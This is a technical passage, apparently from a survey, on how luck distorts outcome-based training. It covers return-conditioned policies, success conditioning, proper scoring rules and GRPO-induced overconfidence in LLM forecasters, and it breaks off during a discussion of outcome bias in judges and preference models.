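Setting a higher target return can lower the policy's average return. Only the large gamble ever returns 5, so a policy with that target always takes it and averages −5, which is worse than the average of about −2.17 for the random policy that produced the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general problem that a high target selects actions whose best results are very good, which may not be the actions with the best average. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that in games against an opponent, a high return in the log may also come from the opponent's weak play.

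This weakness did not show up for a while because most benchmarks for learning from recorded runs, such as simulated walking robots and Atari games, involve little or no chance. In such an environment, an action sequence that once earned a high return will earn it again, so imitating it is sound.

### Which goals this training can reach

Paster and colleagues also worked out exactly when a policy trained in this way will reliably reach the goal that the user sets. Let $I(\tau)$ be the property of a run $\tau$ that serves as its label, such as its return, and let $z$ be the value the user asks for. Assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, and suppose that some runs in the data have the label $z$. The trained policy then always achieves $z$ if and only if

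$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1},\, I(\tau) = z)$$

Both probabilities refer to the recorded data. The condition requires that, given the history and the actions so far, knowing that the run reached the goal does not help predict the next state. A return of 1 fails this test in the gambling game because small gambles win half the time in the full data but every time in the runs with that label. The policy therefore learns from runs in which small gambles never lose, but when it plays the game, they lose half the time.

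Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the return with a label that does not depend on luck. It has three phases:

1. One network sorts the recorded runs into groups. A second network tries to predict the next state from the history, the latest action and the group. Training adjusts the groups so that they do not help with this prediction but do help to predict the agent's actions. The groups then reflect what the agent did and carry as little information as possible about its luck.
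2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned policy trains on the same runs, with the group's average in place of each run's own return.

In the gambling game, the groups could be the three actions, labeled −5, −2.5 and 1. A user who asks for 1 then gets the safe action every time.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action from the recorded data. They used the gambling game, the board game Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and the number puzzle 2048. The best possible average score was 1 in each. The table gives the best score that each method reached, with the standard deviation over three training runs in brackets:

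| Method | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPER | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.99 (0.03) | 0.81 (0.06) |
| CQL | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.70 (0.09) |
| Decision Transformer | −0.02 (0.24) | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.57 (0.05) |

ESPER did best or tied for best on all three. But the Decision Transformer beat CQL at Connect Four, so conditioning on returns is not always the worse choice when chance affects the outcome.

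Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, objected that ESPER allowed for chance in the next state but not in the reward. ESPER could also give the same label to two groups with very different behavior if their average returns matched, and the policy would then mix them.

Yang and colleagues' method labels each run with a learned description of its future. A constraint keeps this description from adding any information about the next reward or state to what the history and latest action already give. A separate model estimates the average return for each description. In use, the program samples many descriptions and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate. They proved that this estimate equals the policy's true average return if the constraint holds exactly, the models fit perfectly and the data match the environment.

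They tested the method on FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. It did about as well as a Decision Transformer when a fairly good policy had produced the data, and better when the data came from poorer policies. The method could not combine the good parts of different runs. Gao, Wu and colleagues instead added value estimates to Decision Transformer, partly because it performs poorly when outcomes depend on chance.

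### Why the success rate does not fall

These failures seem to conflict with a theorem by Russo, who proved that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. The proof starts from the multiplier $1 + A/V$. The new policy's average advantage in a state, measured against the old policy, is

$$\sum_a \pi_+(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) + \frac{1}{V(s)}\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)^2$$

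The first sum on the right is zero because a policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero, and the second sum cannot be negative. So in every state the new policy's actions are on average at least as good as the old policy's, which means the overall success rate cannot fall.

Dividing by $V(s)$ gives what Russo calls the action-influence identity:

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)}{V(s)} \;=\; \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi_+(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} \;=\; \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2$$

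The left side is the relative improvement from acting on the new policy in that state. The middle expression is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The right side is the action-influence, which measures how much the choice of action changes the chance of success. Its mean and standard deviation are taken over the old policy's choices.

The three quantities are equal in every state, so success conditioning changes the policy a lot only in states where the old policy varied its actions and that variation strongly affected the chance of success. If all of its actions in a state succeeded equally often, or if it always took the same action there, the policy for that state stays the same.

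Russo illustrates the weak case with a choice between two slot machines. One succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the old policy plays each half the time. The first machine therefore accounts for 49.5% of the successful runs and the second for 50.5%, and the new policy plays them at those rates. Its success rate is 0.50005, a gain of 0.00005. Always playing the better machine would have gained 0.005, a hundred times as much.

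Russo also shows that success conditioning solves a trust-region problem, in which a method looks for the best policy within a limited distance of the old one. It maximises

$$\sum_s d_{\pi_0}(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

where $d_{\pi_0}(s)$ is how often the old policy visits state $s$ in a run. This sum approximates the gain in the success rate, ignoring the fact that a new policy will visit different states. The limit applies to the chi-squared divergence, added up over the states that successful runs visit. Widely used methods such as TRPO and PPO also keep the new policy near the old one, but their users choose the limit. In success conditioning the limit equals the total action-influence, so the data set it.

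The chi-squared measure divides each squared change in probability by the old probability, so a fixed limit on it tightly restricts rare actions. An action with a small probability $\delta$ can rise only to a constant multiple of $\sqrt{\delta}$. If the best action appeared once in 10,000 choices, its probability can rise only to about one in 100, ignoring constant factors.

Repeating the procedure on fresh runs from each new policy gives larger gains. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that exact repetition converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy took. In a one-step problem, the probability of an action after $k$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,Q(a)^k$. For the two slot machines, each round multiplies the odds of playing the better one by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. The policy therefore needs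 148 rounds to play it 95% of the time, although anyone who knew the two success rates could choose it immediately.

Brun and Sun's upper bound on the number of rounds can be far larger for tasks with many steps, though typical tasks may need fewer rounds. They argue that the slowness "can be viewed as a feature", because each policy stays close to the one before.

Repetition also helps in the gambling game when the target is a return of 1. The average return is −0.17 after the first round, 0.30 after the second and 0.61 after the third, because each round halves the policy's odds of choosing the small gamble relative to the safe action. With a target of 5, the policy takes the large gamble every time from the first round on, and later rounds cannot change that.

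### Success and the goal behind it

The target of 5 also shows why the theorem and the failures are compatible, since the theorem's guarantee covers only the quantity used to filter the runs. If a return of 5 counts as success, the random policy succeeds in one run out of six and the trained policy in one out of two. Training triples the success rate, which the theorem allows, but lowers the average return from −2.17 to −5.

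Even with the right success criterion, training only on successful runs can improve on the recorded policy and still fall far short of the best option. Yang and colleagues tested a choice between one option that succeeds 90% of the time and another that succeeds 10% of the time. The recorded policy had taken the better option in only 10% of runs, so each option supplied the same number of successes, and the trained policy chose between them at random. This raised the success rate from 18% to 50%, still far below the better option's 90%, which their own method nearly reached. A second round on fresh runs would raise the rate to 82%.

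In tasks with many steps, successful runs also depend partly on luck that imitation cannot reproduce. Suppose a delivery robot rarely succeeds unless a bridge is open, which happens on one day in ten. Nearly all the successful runs cross the bridge. A robot trained on them can copy the driving in those runs, but the bridge will still be closed on nine days in ten, and the filtered data contain few examples of what to do then.

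Russo's bound on the effect of imperfect training takes this into account. If $\Delta$ is the trained model's excess prediction error on successful runs, its success rate differs from that of the exact policy $\pi_+$ by at most

$$\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$$

$M$ is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often $\pi_+$ would visit a state to how often the successful runs visited it. If the robot finds the bridge closed on 90% of days, but it was closed in only 9% of the successful runs, $M$ is 10. An excess error of 0.001 could then change the success rate by up to 7 percentage points, compared with 2 points if $M$ were 1.

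When a language model writes an answer without outside input, $M$ is exactly 1, because each token it chooses is simply added to the text. This is one reason filtering works more reliably for written answers than the gambling example might suggest. $M$ is not guaranteed to be 1 when a model browses websites or calls other programs, if their responses vary by chance.

### Turning returns into successes

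Many tasks produce a numerical return with no natural line between success and failure. For these tasks, Russo rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each run a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. A policy's expected success rate then equals its expected rescaled return, so the guarantee applies to the return itself. Weighting each run by its rescaled return has the same effect on average, without the extra randomness of the labels.

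In practice, trainers more often set a threshold and keep the runs above it. In the prize example, the agent can take 200 dollars or an 80% chance of 300. The old policy takes each option half the time and averages 220 dollars. Whether filtering improves on that average depends on the threshold.

| What counts as success | Success rate of the gamble | Success rate of the sure 200 dollars | New probability of gambling | New average payout |
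|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 150 dollars | 80% | 100% | 44% | 217.8 |
| Label drawn with probability payout/300 | 80% | 67% | 55% | 221.8 |
| More than 250 dollars | 80% | 0% | 100% | 240.0 |

The low threshold makes the policy worse because it penalizes the gamble for sometimes losing and doesn't account for the size of the win. The high threshold produces the best policy in one step, but it would favor the gamble just as strongly at much worse odds.

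Russo's formula for an arbitrary success criterion separates these two effects. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the action-influence with the faithful random labels and $\tilde{\mathcal{I}}$ the action-influence with the threshold. In any one state,

$$\frac{\text{gain with the threshold}}{\text{gain with faithful labels}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}}{\mathcal{I}}} \times \text{correlation}$$

The gains are measured in the true return, and the correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two criteria. In the prize example, the square root is 11 with the high threshold and the correlation is +1, so the gain is 11 times as large. With the low threshold, the square root is about 1.2, but the correlation is −1, so the gain becomes a loss.

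Russo applied the formula to a simulated choice among 100 slot machines. Ninety-nine paid 0.5 on average but often paid close to 0 or 1, and the last reliably paid about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds improved the policy much more than faithful labels did, because the reliable machine cleared them far more often than the others did. Very high thresholds made the policy worse than the random one it started from, because the volatile machines were then more likely than the reliable one to clear them.

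In the gambling game, the faithful labels are safer but slower. With returns rescaled from the range −15 to 5, one round raises the average return from −2.17 to −1.69. The policy improves in every round but needs 13 rounds to take the safe action 95% of the time.

### What to check before filtering

A trainer should first compare actions on all the runs, including the ones the filter would discard. If the filter favors actions with lower average returns, it is selecting for risk. In the gambling game, this comparison would rule out a target of 5. The trainer has to keep the failures at least until the comparison is done, and the comparison cannot evaluate actions that are missing from the data.

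The frequency of chance events should also be compared between the full data and the kept runs. If gambles win 80% of the time in the full data and 100% of the time in the kept runs, the trained policy will not match the results of the kept runs. A trainer who wants success can still use the filter, but should forecast the new policy's performance from the full data.

Each goal also needs its own data. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, studied agents that pursue several goals and learn from a shared pool of runs, with each run relabeled as a success for whatever it achieved. Pooling the runs averages together the policies for the different goals, which can lower performance more than filtering raises it. In their example with two goals, performance fell by 13%. To correct this, they trained a second model to imitate all the actions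 regardless of goal, and used the ratio of the two models to reweight the original policy for each goal. The median improvement was only 3% on a standard set of tasks, but 149% when they skewed the mix of actions and 62% when they skewed the mix of goals.

After training, Russo's identity offers a cheap estimate of how much the policy has improved. The trainer does not need any new runs or labels:

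1. Set aside some successful runs of the old policy.
2. At every state in those runs, get the full list of action probabilities from the old policy and from the new one.
3. For each action, square the difference between the two probabilities and divide by the old probability. Add up the results over the actions.
4. Add up these figures over the states in each run, and average the totals over the runs.

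For exact success conditioning, the result estimates the relative improvement in the success rate, to a first approximation. The calculation must use all the actions in each state, because using only the recorded actions, which come from successful runs, would bias it. If the result is near zero, filtering has achieved almost nothing, and a method that estimates values or advantages may make better use of the same data.

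A large value is harder to interpret. It measures progress on whatever the trainer counted as success. With a target of 5 in the gambling game, the value is 2, meaning that the success rate triples, but the average return gets worse. Sampling noise also moves the policy. In 10,000 runs of Russo's two slot machines, about 5,000 succeed, and there is roughly a 24% chance that most of those successes come from the worse machine. A policy that copies their proportions exactly will show, on average, about three times as much movement as it would with unlimited data. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in large-scale training. A trainer can at least repeat the filtering on a separate set of runs and see whether the policy moves in the same direction.

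## Training agents to predict chance events

An agent that forecasts an experiment or an election states a probability and is rewarded based on a single outcome. A forecast of 70% can be exactly right even if the event does not happen, but the trainer sees only whether it happened. The reward for a single question therefore depends largely on luck. This luck can average out over thousands of questions, but only if the reward and the training algorithm both weight each possible outcome correctly.

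### Rewards for being right and rewards for being calibrated

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and an agent earns 1 point for correctly predicting whether it will happen and 0 points otherwise. If the agent answers "yes" with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

The expected reward is highest at $q = 1$, so training pushes the agent towards answering "yes" every time. That suits a user who only needs the more likely answer, but it leaves out the 30% chance that the event will not happen. The same formula applies if the agent states a probability and its reward is the probability it gave to the actual result, so this reward also favors a forecast of 100%.

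A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, written as a reward, is $-(q-y)^2$. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result. For the event with probability 0.7, the expected Brier reward is

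$$-0.7(1-q)^2 - 0.3q^2 = -0.21 - (q-0.7)^2$$

The best forecast is 0.7, and the remaining loss of 0.21 is luck that no forecaster can avoid. The table gives the expected reward of four forecasts under each rule:

| Forecast | Probability given to the actual result | Brier reward | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.250 | −0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | −0.210 | −0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.250 | −0.765 |
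| 0.99 | 0.70 | −0.294 | −1.389 |

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied a proper score to language models that answer questions and state their confidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model often could not know the answer. They measured the expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's mean confidence and the share of its answers that were correct. The error was 0.37 after training with a right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 after training with a Brier term for the stated confidence. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% without the Brier term and 62.1% with it. The improvement carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the error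 fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence. If an answer is correct with probability $p$ and the model reports $p$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so a more reliable answer always has a higher expected reward. Replacing the squared error with the log score would not guarantee this. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would get 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average.

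### Three advantage estimates

Training algorithms convert the score into an estimate of the advantage before using it, and this conversion can distort a correct reward.

Three algorithms are common for language models. PPO (proximal policy optimization) subtracts a value predicted by a second model. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) applies the leave-one-out baseline to a group of answers to the same question. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the estimates are:

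| Method | Advantage estimate |
|---|---|
| PPO | $r_i - \hat V(s)$ |
| RLOO | $r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_j,\ j \neq i)$ |
| GRPO | $\big(r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)\big) / \big(\operatorname{std}(r) + \epsilon\big)$ |
| GRPO without the division | $r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)$ |

Here $\hat V(s)$ is the predicted value and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. PPO and RLOO subtract valid baselines. Subtracting the mean of the whole group gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO estimate, so it shortens the step without changing its direction. But dividing by the standard deviation scales the step by an amount that depends on the outcome, because all the forecasts in a group face the same outcome and that outcome affects the spread of their scores.

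### Overconfidence under GRPO

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) compared the four estimates on two tasks, using the log score as the reward. The synthetic task had 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own probability of "yes", drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each question's answer was drawn once with that probability. The model was a simple table that chose a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category.

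In the other task, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real experiments. Biologists had used the gene-editing technique CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes and measured the effects on other genes. The model estimated the probability that reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The test used genes that were not targeted in the training examples.

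| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

Accuracy is nearly equal because it depends only on whether a forecast falls on the correct side of 0.5. In the synthetic task, GRPO moved every forecast to 0.99 or 0.01, depending on whether the category's rate was above or below 0.5, so the forecasts no longer distinguished a rate of 0.60 from one of 0.95. Rates above 0.5 average about 0.75, so forecasts of 0.99 are too high by about 0.24 on average, which matches the measured error.

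The CRISPR figure probably overstates the error a careful team would get with GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the training step where the other methods scored best on validation data, but GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier. They wanted to see where GRPO would end up, but a team that stopped training at GRPO's best point might have found a smaller error. The synthetic result does not depend on this choice, and it stayed the same when they varied how many times they updated the model on each batch and how tightly they limited each update.

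### How the division moves the target

A proper score balances frequent small gains against rarer large losses. Near a forecast of 0.7, raising the forecast by one percentage point improves the log score by about 0.014 if the event happens and worsens the score by about 0.033 if the event does not happen. When the true probability is 0.7, the two effects cancel on average, because 0.7 × 0.014 and 0.3 × 0.033 are both about 0.01.

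Dividing by the standard deviation upsets this balance. Suppose the agent draws the forecasts 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Their log scores have a standard deviation of 0.118 if the event happens and 0.284 if it does not. GRPO therefore shrinks the advantages 2.4 times as much when the event fails to happen, which is when high forecasts should be penalized. The table shows each forecast's score minus the group's mean, and then the averages over both outcomes:

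| Forecast | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average | Average with the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.147 | +0.327 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 0.7 | +0.007 | +0.039 | +0.017 | +0.08 |
| 0.8 | +0.140 | −0.366 | −0.012 | +0.45 |

Without the division, only the correct forecast has a positive average. With it, the forecast of 0.8 gets the largest boost.

A simple approximation shows where this leads. If the forecasts are closely bunched around a value $m$, the standard deviation of their log scores is proportional to $1/m$ when the event happens and to $1/(1-m)$ when it does not. Dividing by these amounts multiplies the weights of the two outcomes by $m$ and $1-m$. For an event with true probability $p$, the update then aims for a forecast with these odds:

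$$\text{target odds} \approx \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m}{1-m}$$

If the true probability is 0.7 and the forecasts are around 0.7, the target odds are $(7/3)^2 \approx 5.4$, or a probability of about 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target rises to about 0.93, and after that to 0.97. The target is correct only when the forecasts are around 0.5. The approximation assumes a large group, ignores $\epsilon$, and gives the direction of training but not its speed. It agrees with Bereket and Leskovec's simulations, in which GRPO's estimates were nearly correct for a policy that spread its forecasts evenly and became more biased as the forecasts concentrated above one half.

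Using another proper score would not help. Damani and colleagues give a general formula for the slopes of such scores, and for any smooth one the ratio of the two standard deviations is $1-m$ to $m$, which leads to the same target odds. Dividing by the standard deviation in effect restores the right-or-wrong reward. A forecast one standard deviation above the group's average gets an advantage of about +1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not. If the event has a 70% chance, the average advantage is about 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is also the slope of the right-or-wrong reward.

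Ranking forecasts by how close they came to the outcome can create the same pressure, because a ranking also discards the size of the errors. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a method that ranks a model's own forecasts this way and trains it to prefer the higher-ranked ones. If an event has probability 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 would rank above the correct forecast whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

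### AlphaBet

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. Let $q(k)$ be the probability of outcome $k$ given the evidence the agent has found, and let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the agent's scores when outcome $k$ occurs. They proved that in a large group, GRPO's average update points towards the forecast

$$\tilde q(k) = \frac{q(k)/(\sigma_k + \epsilon)}{\sum_j q(j)/(\sigma_j + \epsilon)}$$

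This target equals the correct forecast only if the scores vary by the same amount under every outcome. Otherwise, GRPO gives too much weight to outcomes under which the agent's scores vary little, which can make forecasts too cautious or too confident. For example, in the two-outcome approximation, if the agent's forecasts are around 0.3 for an event with probability 0.7, their target is 0.5 instead of 0.7. The proof assumes that all the forecasts in a group use the same evidence, but in practice each may follow a different search.

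They fix this by subtracting the group's mean and leaving out the division. They used this method to train AlphaBet, an agent that searches a dated news archive, reads articles, runs calculations and then gives a probability for each outcome. The training data covered 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on real events. The agent forecast most events on several dates before the result was known, which made 3,965 forecasting tasks in total. For each task, it could read only articles available by that date.

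Ye and colleagues tested the agent on later events from two benchmarks, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Model | Brier, Forecast-Dojo | Accuracy | Brier, FutureX | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| AlphaBet, trained from GLM-4.5-Air | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
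| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

Most of AlphaBet's improvement on Forecast-Dojo came from turning evidence into better probabilities. When AlphaBet and the untrained model read the same articles, AlphaBet's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Replacing the articles the untrained model had found with those AlphaBet had found improved either model's score by only about 0.015. AlphaBet still did worse than the market's forecasts.

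Removing the division accounts for only some of the gains, so Ye and colleagues also trained matched pairs of models with and without it. On Forecast-Dojo, where lower is better, the models trained with a Brier reward scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, and those trained with a log reward scored 0.779 and 0.687. Both models trained with the division did worse than the model had done before training. Some of the gap under the Brier reward came from unusable answers: 121 out of 3,188 with the division and 3 without it. The difference remained significant when they compared only usable forecasts, but accuracy did not differ significantly.

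### Other forecasters trained on resolved questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, had already dropped the division for practical reasons. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without the division. Extreme forecasts are sometimes correct, so these shares alone do not prove overconfidence, but the model also gave a probability of 1 in output that included a warning that it might have missed something.

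Without the division, the model began to mix Chinese with English and to produce broken sentences. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, unexplained answers and text in the wrong language, and trained on another 100,000 generated questions. The problems became less common but did not disappear. On 1,265 later questions, the model trained without the division had a Brier score of 0.192 and a calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.215 and 0.089 before training. Market prices did better, at 0.151 and 0.043. These Brier scores run from 0 to 1, so they are not comparable with AlphaBet's.

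A larger model also improved without the division. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (Thinking Machines, March 2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward. On a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. It gained only 3 points when trained without Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded.

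Single outcomes are a noisy training signal even with the right algorithm. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested this on school mathematics problems with answers from 25 to 75. One model was rewarded for closeness to the answer, and another for closeness to a random result of 0 or 100, where an answer of 60, for example, gave a 60% chance of 100. The model trained on the answers was correct about 75% of the time, and the model trained on random results about 65%. A model rewarded only for using the right format reached 67.5%, so the random results did not help in a run of 512 examples. Levy's models trained on real resolved questions came to forecast 50% for every question.

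Levy got better results by training on current market prices instead of outcomes, although this teaches a model to match the market, including its mistakes. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that the outcome-based runs used GRPO with the division, a choice Levy regrets and believes weakened their results. Those runs therefore do not show how well a model can learn from outcomes when the estimator is sound.

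Open-ended questions, where the model must name the answer as well as give a probability, need a different reward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a Brier reward alone gives the model little incentive to search for the right answer on hard questions, because correctness barely affects the score when confidence is low. Adding a point for a correct answer improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score. *Curating the Future*, a later account of the same project, reports that training on questions generated from news made the model worse until the developers selected the questions carefully.

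### The case for keeping the division

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that the division acts as an adaptive step size. It makes updates larger on questions whose rewards vary little, where their analysis shows that larger steps are safe. They proved that this speeds up learning under certain conditions. In tests on math problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored higher than the version without the division after 300 training steps, by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. The difference disappeared with a larger model that could already solve most of its training problems.

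These results do not conflict with the forecasting results, because a mathematics problem has a fixed answer. At any point in training, the rewards for a problem have one underlying standard deviation, and dividing by it changes how much that problem counts relative to others. When a model predicts a chance event, the standard deviation of its rewards depends on the outcome, so dividing by it changes how much each outcome counts relative to the others.

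The division can also amplify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's update grows in inverse proportion to the variance of the rewards on a question. This minimum will rise as a forecaster's answers become more consistent during training, because the rewards on each question will vary less.

A trainer who wants a steadier step size could instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In a large batch, one event's outcome barely changes that standard deviation, so the target should stay nearly correct. Ge and colleagues found that this worked less well on mathematics than dividing by each question's own standard deviation.

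### Choosing a reward and checking calibration

The Brier score is the safer default for yes-or-no events. The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily, but it has no lower limit, so trainers usually cap the penalty. Ye and colleagues show that a cap makes the score improper for very rare events. If the penalty stops growing below a probability of 0.001, the forecast with the best expected score for an event with a probability of 0.0005 is zero.

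In Bereket and Leskovec's tests, PPO, RLOO, and GRPO without division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards all gave good calibration. Software that offers GRPO may apply this division by default, so the setting is worth checking. Repeating questions adds no new outcomes, and Turtel and colleagues used each question only once because further passes led the model to learn the answers. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe, goes through 1,024 questions twice but gets most of its improvement from the first pass.

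The test questions should resolve after all the training questions, and the agent must not be able to look up the results. The system in *Do Your Own Research* (2026) blocks prediction-market sites, removes search results from after the forecast date and uses another model to check what remains. Evaluations should also compare training an agent with adjusting an existing model's forecasts after it makes them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for such comparisons with the same data, model and amount of computation.

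A calibration plot can show overconfidence that accuracy does not measure. The evaluator groups the test forecasts into ranges and plots how often the events in each range happened against the average forecast for that range. A calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal. An overconfident model's points lie below it for high forecasts and above it for low ones. In the synthetic task, GRPO's forecasts formed two clusters. Events forecast at 99% happened about 75% of the time, and events forecast at 1% happened about 25% of the time.

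A calibration check needs enough separate events in each range of forecasts. If events forecast at 84% happen 70% of the time, 50 events give a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the 14-point gap is just over two standard errors. Several forecasts of the same event count as one event because they share an outcome. The evaluator also needs the Brier score, since a model that always forecasts the overall average rate can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

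The plot should also be made before training, because some models start out overconfident. If forecasts move towards 0 and 1 during training while accuracy stays the same, a short run without the division will show whether the division is the cause.

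## Judges and written lessons that know the result

A scoring rule can reward a forecast fairly because the agent states a probability, but most decisions don't include one. To reward a choice of treatment or the way an agent handled a refund, a trainer usually asks a person or a language model to grade it. Some agents also grade themselves by writing down what they learned from a run. These judges normally know how the run ended.

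### What judges do with a known result

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) replicated outcome bias with 2,058 people in the United States. They gave participants one of Baron and Hershey's cases, about a physician's decision to operate. Participants rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded, even though the successful operation was the riskier one. The effect appeared again when the same people answered a few weeks later.

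Toubia and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer as each participant, guided by that person's other survey answers. The simulated participants all approved of the operation, and their ratings did not differ significantly with the result. This is weak evidence that models are free of the bias, because uniformly high ratings leave little room for a difference. The simulated participants also trusted medicine more than the real ones did in another case too, where only 4% of them refused a vaccine that carried its own risk of death, compared with about 45% of the real participants.

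Other tests have found strong hindsight effects in models. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated psychological experiments on language models, including one on how knowledge of a result affects judgments of legal responsibility. According to the summary in *Lessons from Luck*, the models showed much larger effects than people. The same summary reports that Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models changed their clinical judgments when shown a patient's complete timeline. These studies used different models and questions, so a trainer cannot assume that a particular judge has or lacks the bias.

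Model judges can also give too much weight to whether the final answer is right. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this as a known bias called "fallacy oversight", in which the judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at the final result.

People who judge their own work make a different mistake, which is to credit skill more readily for good results than for bad ones. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had people hit cartoon moles on a touchscreen. In some periods the feedback depended on their aim, and in others it was random. Positive feedback was almost as common in the random periods (50%) as in the others (56%). Yet the 51 people in the main analysis were significantly more likely to say that skill had determined the feedback when it was positive. Workers who label their own past decisions may therefore dismiss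 failures as bad luck and keep the successes, which would leave a log much like one filtered for success by a trainer.

### Preference labels

Many trainers ask for comparisons instead of grades. A rater looks at two short runs and picks the better one, and the trainer fits a reward function that explains the choices. The fit depends on an assumption about what raters compare. The usual formula is

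$$P(\text{run 1 preferred}) = \operatorname{logistic}\big(\text{score}_1 - \text{score}_2\big)$$

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability. Most methods take the score to be the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards received during the run. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed using the regret instead:

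$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

$V^*(s)$ is the expected return from a state under the best possible policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in that state and following the best policy afterwards. Regret therefore measures how much expected return the choices lost, regardless of what happened next. The score is the negative of the regret, so a run in which every choice was the best one scores zero.

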